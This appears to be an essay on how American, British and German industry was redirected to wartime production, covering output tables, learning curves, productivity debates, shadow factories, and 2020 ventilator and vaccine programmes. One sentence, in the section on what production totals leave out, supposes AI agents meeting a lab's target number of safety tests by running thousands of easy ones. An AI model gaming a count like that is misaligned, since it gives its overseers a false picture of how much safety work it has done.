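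Robert Higgs attributes business caution to uncertainty about property rights. After years of conflict with Roosevelt, investors did not know how much of their property and profits they could keep. Higgs cites a Fortune survey of November 1941 in which about 40 percent of executives expected a semi-socialized economy or a dictatorship after the war. But firms signed contracts in late 1940, as soon as the tax and profit rules improved, even though Roosevelt had just won another term. Higgs could answer that the arrival of businessmen in the war agencies made the administration less threatening.

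Arthur Herman gives much more credit to business leaders, above all Knudsen. Baime (2020), in *How Detroit Factories Retooled During WWII to Defeat Hitler*, quotes Herman's description of Knudsen as the man who built the American armed services into "the greatest military machine in history". Herman is right that companies had started work on drawings, tools and new plants long before the government stopped car production. But voluntary agreements had not cleared car production from the assembly lines by the end of 1941.

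These historians differ most on whether earlier compulsion would have produced weapons sooner. A complete ban on cars in early 1941 might have gained little, because many workers would have had to wait for machine tools and dies. A ban on new car models would probably have helped more. General Motors announced in April 1941 that it planned no new models for 1943, but the industry still used toolmakers to prepare its 1942 models. Reuther called the announcement an idle gesture because those toolmakers could have made dies for aircraft and tanks instead.

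## Output: what the redirected industries produced

American munitions output started from almost nothing. In 1940 the country made 309 tanks and about 6,000 military aircraft. Output peaked around the end of 1943. The table below combines rounded aircraft totals with War Production Board figures that Gropman reproduces for the other products:

| Product | July 1940 to December 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
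|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | about 23,000 | about 48,000 | about 86,000 | about 96,000 |
| Tanks | 4,203 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 |
| Merchant ships | 136 | 760 | 1,949 | 1,786 |
| Army trucks | 208,034 | 647,342 | 648,404 | 620,532 |
| Aircraft bombs, in short tons | 45,000 | 630,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,953,000 |

Other sources give slightly different totals, usually because they cover different periods. In 1944 tank production fell by 40 percent while bomb production rose by a quarter. By then the armed services were ordering what they were using up, rather than more of everything.

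The car industry calculated that its companies supplied about $29 billion of war goods, roughly a fifth of the national total. Chrysler made 35 types of equipment, including tanks, 59,000 anti-aircraft guns, gyrocompasses and devices for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Much of the industry's output came from new government-owned plants, so the total is a better measure of how much production the companies could manage than of how much their old car lines could make.

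### Conversion, new plant, longer hours and productivity

War spending rose from just under 2 percent of national output in 1939 to 40 percent in 1944, while total output grew by 52 percent. If total output in 1939 is set at 100, war output rose from about 2 to 61, and all other output fell from 98 to 91. Economic growth therefore supplied roughly 52 of the 59 extra points of war output, and cuts elsewhere supplied the other 7.

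This understates conversion, because a car factory could switch to tanks while other civilian industries grew. It also starts in a depressed year, when millions were out of work. There was much less slack after 1941. Gropman points out that industrial production grew by 45 percent between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38 percent growth in the ordinary peacetime boom of 1921 to 1924. General growth on that scale can't explain a sevenfold rise in tank production in two years. He attributes the munitions surge to massive conversion and government spending on new plant.

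Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to almost $8.5 billion in 1942 and began to fall late that year, about a year before munitions output peaked. The aircraft industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to 167 million in 1943.

The contribution of labour is easier to measure:

| | 1939 | 1944 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers | 10.2 million | 16.6 million | 63 percent |
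| Average working week | 37.7 hours | 45.2 hours | 20 percent |
| Total hours worked | | | 96 percent |

Any growth in output that these hours don't account for is growth in labour productivity. Gropman says manufacturing output tripled, which would mean output per hour rose by about 53 percent. But he also cites industrial growth of 15 percent a year, which would only double output in five years and leave output per hour almost unchanged. The productivity estimate therefore depends heavily on how statisticians measured output, which is hard to do when factories switch from making cars to making bombers.

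The aircraft industry has better records. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) found that hours worked and floor space both grew to about 2.5 times their January 1942 level, while the number of aircraft produced grew to 3.5 times. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) therefore rose by 35 to 40 percent. In proportional terms, extra labour and plant account for almost three-quarters of the growth in aircraft numbers, and productivity for the rest. Productivity rose by roughly 250 percent if output is measured by aircraft weight, because aircraft were much larger by the end.

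Longer hours raised output mainly at the beginning. In 1942 the average production worker in a typical airframe plant worked nearly 50 hours a week. In 1943 the average fell to about 45 hours and the plants ran fewer shifts, but output kept rising.

### The learning curve

The best-known explanation for rising productivity is that people get better at making a product as they make more of it. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later headed American aircraft production, proposed a formula for this in 1936:

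C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(n) is the labour or cost of the nth unit, C(1) is that of the first, and b determines how steeply the curve falls. The learning rate is the proportion by which C(n) falls each time cumulative output doubles, which is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent means 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.322.

Suppose that the first bomber takes 1,000,000 labour hours and the learning rate is 20 percent:

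| Unit | Labour hours |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000,000 |
| 2nd | 800,000 |
| 4th | 640,000 |
| 8th | 512,000 |
| 16th | 409,600 |
| 32nd | 327,680 |
| 64th | 262,144 |

The 64th bomber comes after six doublings, so it takes 0.8⁶ of the first bomber's hours, or about 262,000. The next 20 percent saving requires another 64 bombers. The first 64 bombers take about 23.9 million hours in total, an average of 374,000 each. A planner who budgeted 262,000 hours for each of them would be about 7 million hours short.

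Spreading the work across several plants delays these savings. If eight plants each built eight of the bombers and learned nothing from one another, the batch would take about 42.8 million hours, although the last bomber would probably be ready sooner. This is one reason it was so useful for competing manufacturers to share drawings and methods.

The formula describes a pattern but does not establish its cause. Costs might fall because of new machinery or general technical progress that would have come anyway. Higher output can also be the result of lower costs, since cheaper products attract more orders and the most efficient factories get the most work. Economists have used wartime records to separate these explanations.

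### Did wartime demand itself reduce costs?

In peacetime, output of a successful product usually grows steadily, so experience and time increase together and it is hard to tell which lowers costs. But in wartime, military needs drove production up quickly and then down again. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses this rise and fall as a natural experiment. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

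They estimated how much of each product's cost decline went with growth in cumulative output and how much with a steady time trend. They used three sets of data:

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of total decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and mostly Ford vehicles | 14 percent | 33 percent |
| Early and late unit costs of 523 military products | 4 percent | 60 percent |
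| Army contract prices, seven branches | 7 percent | 54 percent |

Without a time trend, the same method gave a fall of about 16 percent per doubling in the labour data, and an alternative method gave the classic 20 percent. The paper concludes that experience and the time trend contributed about equally overall. So wartime demand reduced costs, but someone who attributed all of the decline to learning would overestimate how much a large order lowers them.

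The results vary a lot between products. The prices of clothing and other common goods the Army bought rose, and Lafond and colleagues left that branch out of their pooled estimate. Their evidence from contract prices is also fragile, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. An earlier study they discuss found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle stopped growing when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the armoured car.

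"Experience" can also cover anything that grows with cumulative output, including investment and research. This matters for the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel built in American yards. The yards completed 7 in 1941, 597 in 1942 and 1,238 in 1943, while the labour needed per ship fell steeply. The economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning in a well-known 1965 study.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives data on the yards' capital investment and ship quality. The estimated learning rate depended heavily on whether he included the investment. If a yard installs larger cranes while building its first 50 ships, the 51st will take less labour even if nobody has learned anything, but fitting a simple learning curve would attribute the saving to experience. Lafond and colleagues read his results as showing that productivity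 rose mostly because of the additional capital.

Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by sacrificing quality. Some Liberty ships developed serious cracks in their welded hulls, and a few broke in two. Faster welding can save labour while putting the crew at greater risk.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki investigated whether additional orders made aircraft plants more productive. His data come from monthly reports to the Army Air Forces and cover 61 plants and 83 models, which form 204 production lines, each making one model at one plant. They include the labour hours that went into the last aircraft each line delivered each month.

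He first showed that ordinary learning curves for these plants are misleading. The lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 had already been more productive than the others 16 months earlier. Officials sent orders to plants they expected to deliver, so high productivity was partly a cause of high output.

To get around this, he looked at changes in demand that were unrelated to a particular plant's efficiency. For example, in August 1943 the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent against Schweinfurt in Germany, which was beyond the range of escort fighters, and the case for more fighters became much stronger. A fighter plant could then receive more orders whether or not its productivity had improved. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, at all other plants nationwide.

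A 1 percent increase in demand raised a line's output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, so more floor space alone does not explain the gain. In the plants that were using their capacity most intensively at the start of the war, the gain in output per hour was 60 percent larger than in the other plants, and the gain in total factor productivity was about twice as large.

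Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with spare capacity can meet a new order by adding a shift, while a plant that is already stretched has to find a better method. The busiest plants outsourced about 10 percent of their production hours in the six months after a rise in demand, and they limited the growth of absenteeism better than other plants did. He also finds suggestive evidence that they were more likely to replace handwork with production lines.

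The main weakness is that plants were not assigned to the busy group at random. Busy plants were older on average, for example, although the result held when he controlled for age. He also could not cleanly separate the benefits of past experience from those of high current output. Even the less busy plants were running harder than plants normally do in peacetime, so the study offers little evidence about an industry with a lot of unused capacity.

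### Field's case that productivity fell

The economic historian Alexander Field reaches a very different conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, gives the wartime rates in this table, and Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, gives the prewar one:

| Period | Annual change in total factor productivity | Total change over the period |
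|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1941 | +3.05 percent | +44 percent |
| 1941 to 1944 | −3.7 percent | −11 percent |
| 1941 to 1945 | −5.1 percent | −18 percent |
| 1941 to 1948 | −1.4 percent | −9 percent |

He subtracts 0.7 times the growth of labour and 0.3 times the growth of capital from the growth of output. Capital, including plant the government had paid for, grew by 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, so the capital term alone subtracts about two percentage points a year.

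Field attributes the decline mainly to sudden and temporary changes in what factories made. Skills and tools suited to the old products lost much of their value, and shortages and hoarding interrupted production. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942. Gropman reports that the United States had 540,000 tons in stock when it entered the war, slightly more than a year's civilian use, and that new synthetic plants produced just 234,000 tons in 1943.

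Field's conclusion seems to contradict the evidence on learning, but costs can fall during every production run while productivity falls over the whole period. Suppose a factory reduces the labour for a B-24 bomber from 100 units to 50. It then switches to the larger B-29, which takes 300 units at first and 150 by the end. The factory has halved its labour in both runs. Whether it has become more productive depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth:

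| Value of one B-29, in B-24s | Final labour per B-24 equivalent | Change in productivity since the end of the B-24 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | Down by a third |
| 3 | 50 | None |
| 4 | 37.5 | Up by a third |

The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24. It had a longer range, a larger bomb load and a pressurized cabin, but no market test showed how much these improvements were worth. Statisticians who treat the whole price difference as higher quality record more output and higher productivity than those who treat it as inflation.

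Wartime officials had no good way to measure output. Field reports that economists at the Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was estimated from hours worked, which its compilers adjusted upward by an assumed rate of productivity growth. Productivity estimates based on that index therefore largely reproduce that assumed rate.

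Field prefers to compare 1941 with 1948, when factories were mostly making civilian goods, because this avoids having to price munitions. He defends 1941 as a peacetime year because barely 5 percent of the defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had occurred by that December. The choice of 1948 also affects the result, because his capital figures for that year still include plant built for the war, some of which was of little use for civilian production. The comparison is good evidence that the war brought manufacturing few lasting gains in productivity. It is much weaker evidence of how efficiently factories were making tanks in 1944. Field's estimates for the war years do depend on pricing munitions, and he accepts that they are less certain. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by his argument.

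Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Ilzetzki followed individual aircraft models, so he left out most of the disruption from switching between products, while Field included it. An industry that has to redirect its capacity faces that disruption every time it changes products. Much of what workers had learned was also no longer useful once the country stopped making the weapons.

### The German "armaments miracle"

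German output figures are open to similar doubts. According to the official index, arms production more than tripled under Albert Speer while employment in the industry grew by only 30 percent, so output per worker appeared to more than double. In 1946 the economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration the German war economy's one great success.

*Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German “armament miracle”?* (Scherner and Streb, 2017) points out that Speer's own staff compiled the index and chose January and February 1942 as its base because output was unusually low in those months. If output in the base months was 20 percent below normal, for instance, a reported tripling would be an increase to 2.4 times the normal level. The index also left out the strong growth between 1938 and 1940, and after 1942 it probably included weapons made in occupied countries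 and damaged aircraft that firms had only repaired.

The comparison with employment also assumes that the firms' plant hardly grew. Scherner and Streb found in the audit reports of six aircraft makers that fixed assets at most of them had been growing by more than 10 percent a year. This probably understates the growth, because generous tax write-offs reduced the recorded value of plant and firms leased plants that did not appear in their accounts. In the late 1930s, the industry had already built more factory space than it could staff, and it kept investing in the first years of the war. Much of the output that Speer took credit for therefore came from plant that firms had built or ordered before he took office.

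Labour was the tighter limit. Junkers lengthened its average working week from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41. As the army drafted German men, the firms turned increasingly to foreign and forced labour.

Scherner and Streb conclude that Speer's reforms had at best a minor influence on aircraft production. They find that experience and investment explain the growth better, and that contract reform had come years earlier. Aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms output, so a large part of the supposed miracle can't be credited to Speer's reforms. This does not settle what happened in tanks or ammunition, and they acknowledge that aircraft may have been an exception.

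### What the totals leave out

A count of aircraft treats all types equally, regardless of size. Almost a fifth of the roughly 300,000 aircraft the United States produced during the war were trainers. Their airframes averaged about 2,300 pounds, compared with about 24,000 for a heavy transport. Measuring output by weight accounts for size, but not for how well an aircraft flew or whether it was needed.

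By 1945 the armed services were asking for some weapons they did not need. The Army Air Forces reduced its requirements by almost 44,000 aircraft, saving more than $7.5 billion, but the Navy made only small cuts. In January the Navy had asked for 84 more ships, and Gropman suspects that members of Congress with shipyards in their districts had encouraged the request. Roosevelt rejected 72 of the ships, saving $1.5 billion. If the yards had built those 72, they would have appeared in the statistics as additional output.

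The totals also omit what civilians gave up. Consumer spending rose, but people could not buy new cars, and a family that spent the money on restaurant meals instead was not necessarily as well off. Private housebuilding fell from $2.9 billion in 1941 to $0.5 billion in 1944. The economic historian Robert Higgs, quoted in The Daily Signal, calculates that total inflation-adjusted private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943.

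When officials judge a factory by the number of units it delivers, managers have a reason to neglect whatever the count omits. Gropman notes that an average B-24 lasted 237 days and used up about eight engines, twice as many as it carried. An air force needs a large supply of spare engines, but a target for finished bombers gives manufacturers a reason to put every engine into a new aircraft. The problem is worse when a unit's value is hard to judge, as in safety research. An AI lab with a target number of safety tests could meet it by having agents run thousands of easy ones.

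## Preparation before the emergency: trial orders, shadow factories and standby plant

Much of the munitions output of 1942 and 1943 came from work that governments and firms had begun years earlier. Readiness is lead time removed in advance. If a plant would normally need 24 months to reach its planned rate and preparation cuts that to 15, the country has nine months of readiness for that product. There are four main ways to get it, and they shorten different stages of lead time:

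| Form of preparation | What exists when the emergency starts | Lead time it can remove | Cost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Lists of needs and firms, draft laws | Part of the decision | Staff time |
| Trial order | Drawings, tools and experience from a small batch | Part of design, tooling and training | A few expensive units |
| Standby capacity | Plant, tools or trained staff, little used | Most of plant and tooling | Upkeep and idle capital |
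| Order already running | A factory in production | Everything except the build-up to a higher rate | Little, if the buyer wants the goods |

An AI lab could run something like a trial order by rehearsing a move of chips and staff to safety research.

### The Industrial Mobilization Plan

Between the wars, American officers outlined an Industrial Mobilization Plan in 1922 and 1924, then produced full versions in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. The last two would have put a single administrator in charge of the war economy. In August 1939 the new War Resources Board, led by the chairman of U.S. Steel, began reviewing the plan, most of which it endorsed. Roosevelt dissolved the board that November, classified its report and left the plan unused.

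Gropman gives several explanations. The plan was thin, with only 18 pages plus annexes in the 1939 version, partly because Congress allowed so few staff officers in Washington. It also assumed that mobilization would begin on a single "M-Day" with a declaration of war, but the country armed in stages from 1940. The planners had also made no provision for arming the country's allies.

The other explanations are political. The plan would have given military officers a large role in running the economy at the outset. Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in 1918, found this intolerable. Unions, farm groups and many supporters of Roosevelt's domestic reforms opposed the plan, and the president needed their support for re-election. Large companies did not want government control either.

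Politics probably mattered more than the number of pages, since Roosevelt shelved the plan after a board of prominent outsiders had approved most of it, and in 1943 he returned to something close to its central idea by putting one office above the competing agencies. But the M-Day assumption made the political problem worse, because a plan that took effect all at once, with sweeping new laws, was of little use to a president who could only move gradually.

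The planners' surveys of industry remained useful for longer. By 1940 they had covered about 30,000 firms, and more than 90 percent of the Army's negotiated ordnance contracts during the war went to firms on their lists. We can't infer from this how much time the surveys saved, because the planners surveyed the firms most likely to win contracts anyway.

### Educational orders

On 16 June 1938 Congress passed the Educational Orders Act, which let the Army buy small batches of munitions from selected firms so that the firms could learn to make them. The orders helped firms buy special tools and gave their workers practice with military specifications, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up for Victory*. A 1938 news report, reprinted in Elgin Time's *War "Education" for Industry Near* (2009), gave the example of a clock maker that might produce metal parts for artillery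 range finders.

The Army planned to spend $2 million in the first twelve months. As Germany annexed its neighbours, Roosevelt asked for more, and Congress eventually appropriated about $50 million, according to Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II*. That sum also covered production studies and special equipment to keep in storage. It was about half of 1 percent of what the Defense Plant Corporation later authorized for war plants.

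Time's *Munitions Makers* reported that one trial order, for 15,000 shell forgings, went to the Pressed Steel Car Company of Pittsburgh. Winchester, the gunmaker, received one for 500 M1 rifles on 4 April 1939. According to American Rifleman's *Wartime Winchesters*, it completed its first rifles on 27 December 1940, nearly 21 months later. Chrysler delivered its first tank in a little over eight months without any trial order. The comparison is rough, because Chrysler had a large and urgent contract and a new government plant. But a trial order can evidently take a long time to fill, so it has to be placed early. If the Army had waited for the fall of France in June 1940 to place Winchester's order, the same schedule would have produced the first rifles in March 1942.

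It is hard to tell whether these orders made firms faster later. The Army's Ordnance Department thought they had been valuable, but it was judging its own programme. The Act also limited the orders to companies that officials thought large enough to handle big wartime contracts, and American Rifleman's *The Winchester Garand* suggests that past military work helped Winchester win its order. Such companies would probably have been quicker than average without any practice. Officials could have tested the orders fairly by giving them to a random half of the suitable firms and comparing how long each half took to fill its first production contracts.

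### Britain's shadow factories

Britain started earlier and built whole factories. In 1936 the government adopted a rearmament programme, Scheme F, with a deadline of April 1939. To meet it, officials brought forward £12 million of aircraft spending without checking whether the industry could build that many aircraft. It could not, so the Air Ministry turned to the car makers, as Ritchie explains in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*. The "shadow" factories therefore began as a way to meet a peacetime deadline, though officials also valued them as capacity for a war.

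The state owned the factories and the car companies managed them for a fee. Hansard (1937), the record of parliamentary debates, gives the terms:

- In the first year, a company received £5,000 for setting up an airframe factory and £20,000 or £24,000 for an engine factory.
- Once production started, it earned £75 per engine and £200 or £225 per airframe.
- It also kept a share of any savings below an agreed cost.
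- After production ended, it would maintain the factory in good running order, on terms to be settled later.

The last of these terms would have turned the factories into standby capacity if war had not come.

Five car companies made parts for the Mercury, an engine designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company, and Austin and Bristol assembled the engines. The Air Ministry had wanted each company to make about half of the engine, so that the car industry would learn to build complete engines. The companies objected that this would double the cost of jigs and tools and might cause delay. The ministry gave way, accepting less training in return for an earlier start.

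Dividing the engine this way limited the group's output to that of its slowest company. If four companies make enough parts for 100 engines a month and the fifth makes enough for 60, the group can assemble only 60. Humber became the slowest. In February 1937 it had received only 210 of the 3,000 drawings it needed for jigs and tools. By December its trouble with the blower, which forces air into the engine, was threatening the whole group's output.

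Construction of Austin's new works near Birmingham began in August 1936, and the factories in Coventry were all making parts by the end of October 1937, according to Designing Buildings' *Shadow Factories study*. The ministry had authorized the first engines in November 1936, and the group reached its planned monthly output 23 months later, in October 1938. New aircraft engine plants in America later took the same time on average. The shadow factories were no faster than other factories, but Britain started early enough that most of the delay came before the war.

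| Month | Engines delivered that month | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938 | 42 | 72 |
| September 1938 | 96 | 218 |
| June 1939 | 340 | 3,147 |
| September 1939 | 342 | 4,269 |
| June 1940 | 747 | 8,317 |

The group missed its target of 4,000 engines by April 1939, though Ritchie finds no evidence that engine shortages held up aircraft production. The government caused some of the delay. It had authorized only the first 2,000 sets of engines and spares, and early in 1938 the official in charge of production quietly advised managers to slow down so they would not run out of work. The ministry ordered another 2,000 engines after Germany annexed Austria that March.

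The car companies were soon making the engine for less than Bristol did. Their first 500 cost an average of £1,915 each, the next 500 £1,306 and the 500 after that £1,197, while Bristol's engines cost about £1,490 each. Newer machinery may account for part of the difference.

The airframe factories did worse at first because the aircraft they had prepared to build were out of date when production began in 1938. The Battle bomber was already obsolete, and better designs had surpassed the Blenheim. The engine group was better protected against design changes because its managers had expected them and mostly bought general-purpose machine tools. In 1939 they could therefore plan to make a second Bristol engine, the Pegasus, alongside the Mercury.

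From 1938 the government added more factories, now mainly as capacity for war. One at Castle Bromwich, under the car maker Lord Nuffield, was meant to build 240 Spitfires a month. It had not delivered any by May 1940, when the government handed it to the arms maker Vickers. Ritchie still judges the later schemes much more successful than the early ones, mainly because aircraft designs had begun to change more slowly. Aircraft that first appeared in 1938 and 1939 stayed useful, in modified form, until 1945, which the planners could not have counted on.

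Rolls-Royce's new plants give an idea of what preparation cost. The government paid £2 million for a factory at Crewe planned to make 303 engines a month, and £5 million for one at Glasgow planned to make 400. Glasgow cost almost twice as much per engine of monthly capacity because it had to keep working if bombers destroyed the company's other plants, and because it relied more on unskilled workers and specialized machines.

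Officials were less willing to pay for equipment that would sit in storage. When the ministry asked Rolls-Royce how it might make 10,000 engines a year in wartime, the company proposed spending £100,000 on spare machine tools, jigs and patterns. The plan never reached the Air Council, the ministry's governing body, mainly because an official objected that car factories would be available in a war anyway. Standby capacity is also easy to cut in quiet years, as happened to Western shell production after the Cold War.

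Preparing one part of a weapon doesn't help much if another part is late. By May 1938 Rolls-Royce had delivered more than 1,000 Merlin engines, but only 160 had flown, because the airframes were behind schedule.

### British and French orders in America

Foreign buyers paid for a good deal of America's industrial preparation. By the second half of 1940 Britain had ordered 11,000 American aircraft and received 2,800 since late 1938, according to Time's *Mr. Knudsen's Eggs*. Manufacturers needed more plant and workers to deliver the rest, and there was talk of Britain financing 38 more factories. Gropman credits British and French purchases with helping to lay the foundation for the aircraft industry's later growth.

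These orders could also be much larger than educational orders. Pullman-Standard, a maker of railway cars, was tooling up part of a Pennsylvania plant for an Allied order of 200,000 shell forgings, 13 times as many as in Pressed Steel's educational order. Because Packard had a contract to build the Merlin engine for Britain, an American company was already making it when the Army Air Forces wanted it for their P-51 fighter.

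But foreign orders do not guarantee readiness, and those of the First World War did little to arm American troops. A plant busy making another country's shells has experienced workers, but it may have no spare capacity for a new customer, and its dies may not fit that customer's designs. The orders of 1939 and 1940 were more useful, partly because many were for American-designed aircraft and partly because the United States had more time to add plant before it entered the war.

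### When readiness is worth its cost

A government should pay a standing cost for readiness when

p × m × v > c

Here p is the chance that the emergency starts in a given year, m is the number of months preparation takes off the lead time, v is the value of having output a month sooner, and c is the annual cost.

Suppose a standby plant costs $20 million a year, the chance of war is 5 percent a year, the plant would save six months if war came, and each month saved is worth $100 million. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 6 × $100 million, or $30 million a year, so the plant is worth keeping. It would break even if it saved only four months, or if the chance of war were about 3.3 percent a year.

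The table applies the same chance of war and the same value per month to other kinds of preparation. All the figures are illustrative.

| Preparation | Annual cost | Months saved | Chance the product is still wanted | Expected annual benefit | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby plant | $20 million | 6 | 100 percent | $30 million | Yes |
| Standby plant for a product that may be obsolete | $20 million | 6 | 50 percent | $15 million | No |
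| Stored machine tools, with dies still to make | $8 million | 1 | 100 percent | $5 million | No |
| Trial order costing $30 million, useful for four years | $7.5 million | 2 | 100 percent | $10 million | Yes |

The stored tools do badly because, as in the earlier bomber-plant schedule, the factory would still be waiting for dies.

By the same calculation, running orders are a cheap form of readiness. If the standby plant could earn $15 million a year by making something people want, its net cost would fall to $5 million. It would then be worth keeping even if there were a 50 percent chance that its wartime product was obsolete.

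Estimates of the benefit of preparing early often leave out the chance that the emergency never comes. Acquisition Talk's *Lessons in mobilization* (2022) quotes a Korean War-era estimate that buying $500 million of slow-to-make equipment in advance would add about $18 billion to aircraft production capability in the first two years of mobilization, a ratio of 36 to 1. This assumes that mobilization happens. If the chance of mobilization during the equipment's useful life were below 1 in 36, or about 2.8 percent, the expected extra output would be worth less than the equipment, even before counting the cost of building the aircraft.

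## Speed without total war: ventilators, vaccines and artillery shells

Since 2020, governments have suddenly needed many more ventilators, vaccines and artillery shells. They had plenty of money and some legal power, but they did not run the economy as the War Production Board had. Carmakers filled a large ventilator order in about five months. The US Army was still far short of its target for shells more than three years after it began expanding production.

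### Ventilators in 2020

At the start of March 2020, planners in the English health service thought they might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators in a bad epidemic. They had about 7,400 ventilators, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The British government bought what it could abroad and, on 16 March, appealed to manufacturers to make more in a programme called the ventilator challenge.

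| Date in 2020 | Ventilators available | Estimated need or target |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 7,400 (England) | Up to 90,000 beds |
| Week of 13 April | 10,900 | 17,500 beds (England, revised estimate) |
| End of April | 11,500 | 18,000 |
| End of June | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| About 3 August | 30,000 | 30,000, due by the end of June |

The challenge had produced only about 200 machines by the April peak. Hospitals coped because far fewer patients needed ventilators than planners had feared. On 14 April, patients occupied 3,880 of England's ventilator beds and 2,938 were empty. By mid-September the government had sent hospitals only about 2,150 of the roughly 26,000 machines it had acquired, and most of the rest were in warehouses. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee recognized the achievement but concluded that the government had lost "a crucial month" because it had no plan for finding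 extra equipment (WiredGov, *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*, 2020).

In the United States, General Motors began working in March with Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle. On 8 April the health department announced its first ventilator contract under the Defense Production Act. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that more than 6,000 machines were due by the end of May and the rest by August. GM delivered its first machines by early May and completed the $489 million order of 30,000 in 154 days, according to Inside Indiana Business' *GM, Ventec Complete Order for 30K Ventilators*.

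Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a simpler ventilator, which GE had licensed from Airon, a small company in Florida. In mid-April, GE received a contract for 50,000 of them. Ford was also delivering by early May, according to the Sun Journal, and both carmakers ended their ventilator work around the end of August.

These were two of many orders. Between 30 March and 28 May, the health department awarded ten contracts for about 198,000 ventilators, worth nearly $2.9 billion, according to its inspector general's report, *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. Officials told auditors that nearly all of the 181,000 ventilators on priority-rated contracts had arrived by September, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*. The stockpile already had a glut when the Sun Journal counted just over 94,000 deliveries. The government later spent $200 million sending 8,722 ventilators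 abroad and had trouble tracing many of them, according to ABC 17 News' *US spent $200 million sending 8,722 ventilators around the world*.

Compulsion probably did little to get GM started, since the company had joined Ventec weeks before the contract. The priority rating helped manufacturers get parts, and having a single federal buyer ended some of the bidding between states. GM also gave up little by making ventilators. The pandemic had closed American car factories in March, and they did not begin to reopen until May, so the company had idle engineers and floor space and few car sales to lose.

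### Why existing designs were faster

GM worked from Ventec's existing ventilator instead of designing its own. It sent engineers to study the machine and work out how GM's suppliers and purchasing power could help increase production, as EV Design & Manufacturing describes. A proven design already has drawings, suppliers, test procedures and evidence that it works on patients. Designers starting from scratch have to finish most of these before a factory can start.

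Approval was the longest step. Britain's medical regulator normally took 18 to 24 months to approve a ventilator. It offered emergency authorization in 2020, but each design still had to pass its tests. The National Audit Office found that all four designs the government ordered through the challenge were based on existing machines. The largest order went to Penlon, which modified its own anaesthesia machine and had a group of car and aerospace companies build it in quantity. Officials thought five new designs could also have passed with more time, but no longer needed them by May and June.

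The requirements for the new designs also kept changing, as they had for Ford's bombers. The first specification, on 14 March, described a very basic machine. Doctors then learned more about the disease, and by the fourth version, on 10 April, the regulator wanted more sophisticated features such as suction and assisted breathing. A team that had designed a machine to the first specification had to start changing it within days. Established ventilators were more likely to have the extra features already.

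The British government nevertheless paid for many designs at once. It received more than 5,000 responses, supported 17 participants and covered their reasonable costs until it dropped them. About one in five of the 17 succeeded. If each had that chance of passing in time, independently of the others, backing only one would probably have produced nothing, but backing all 17 would have given the government a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Their chances were not fully independent, because a new specification could set back every team at once.

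This insurance was expensive. Of the £277 million spent on the challenge, £113 million went on designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators the government did not buy. But even with that spending included, the machines it did buy through the challenge cost about £18,300 each on average, against £22,300 for those the health department bought on the world market. The comparison is rough because the machines differed widely in what they could do.

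### Vaccines: manufacturing before approval

A drug company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. In 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed ordered vaccines from six companies while their trials were still running or had yet to begin. In July it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer bore the risk of failure but knew it had a buyer if it succeeded. Moderna, a much smaller company, also received public money for development.

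Large final trials of both vaccines began on 27 July, and the companies made doses while they waited for the results. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, and deliveries began within days. By the end of January the companies had released about 64 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

The time saved is easy to calculate. Suppose trials and approval take six months and it takes eight months to build up production. Done one after the other they take 14 months, but if both start at once they take eight. The buyer saves six months without shortening the trials at all. The extra cost is the chance that the production money is wasted, so starting early is worthwhile when

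q × m × v > (1 − q) × K

As in the formula for readiness, m is the number of months saved and v is the value of each. The chance that the vaccine works is q, and K is the production spending lost if it fails. If q is 60 percent and K is $500 million, the expected loss is $200 million. With six months saved, starting early is worthwhile if each month is worth more than about $56 million. A month was worth far more than that in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a week and had closed much of the economy.

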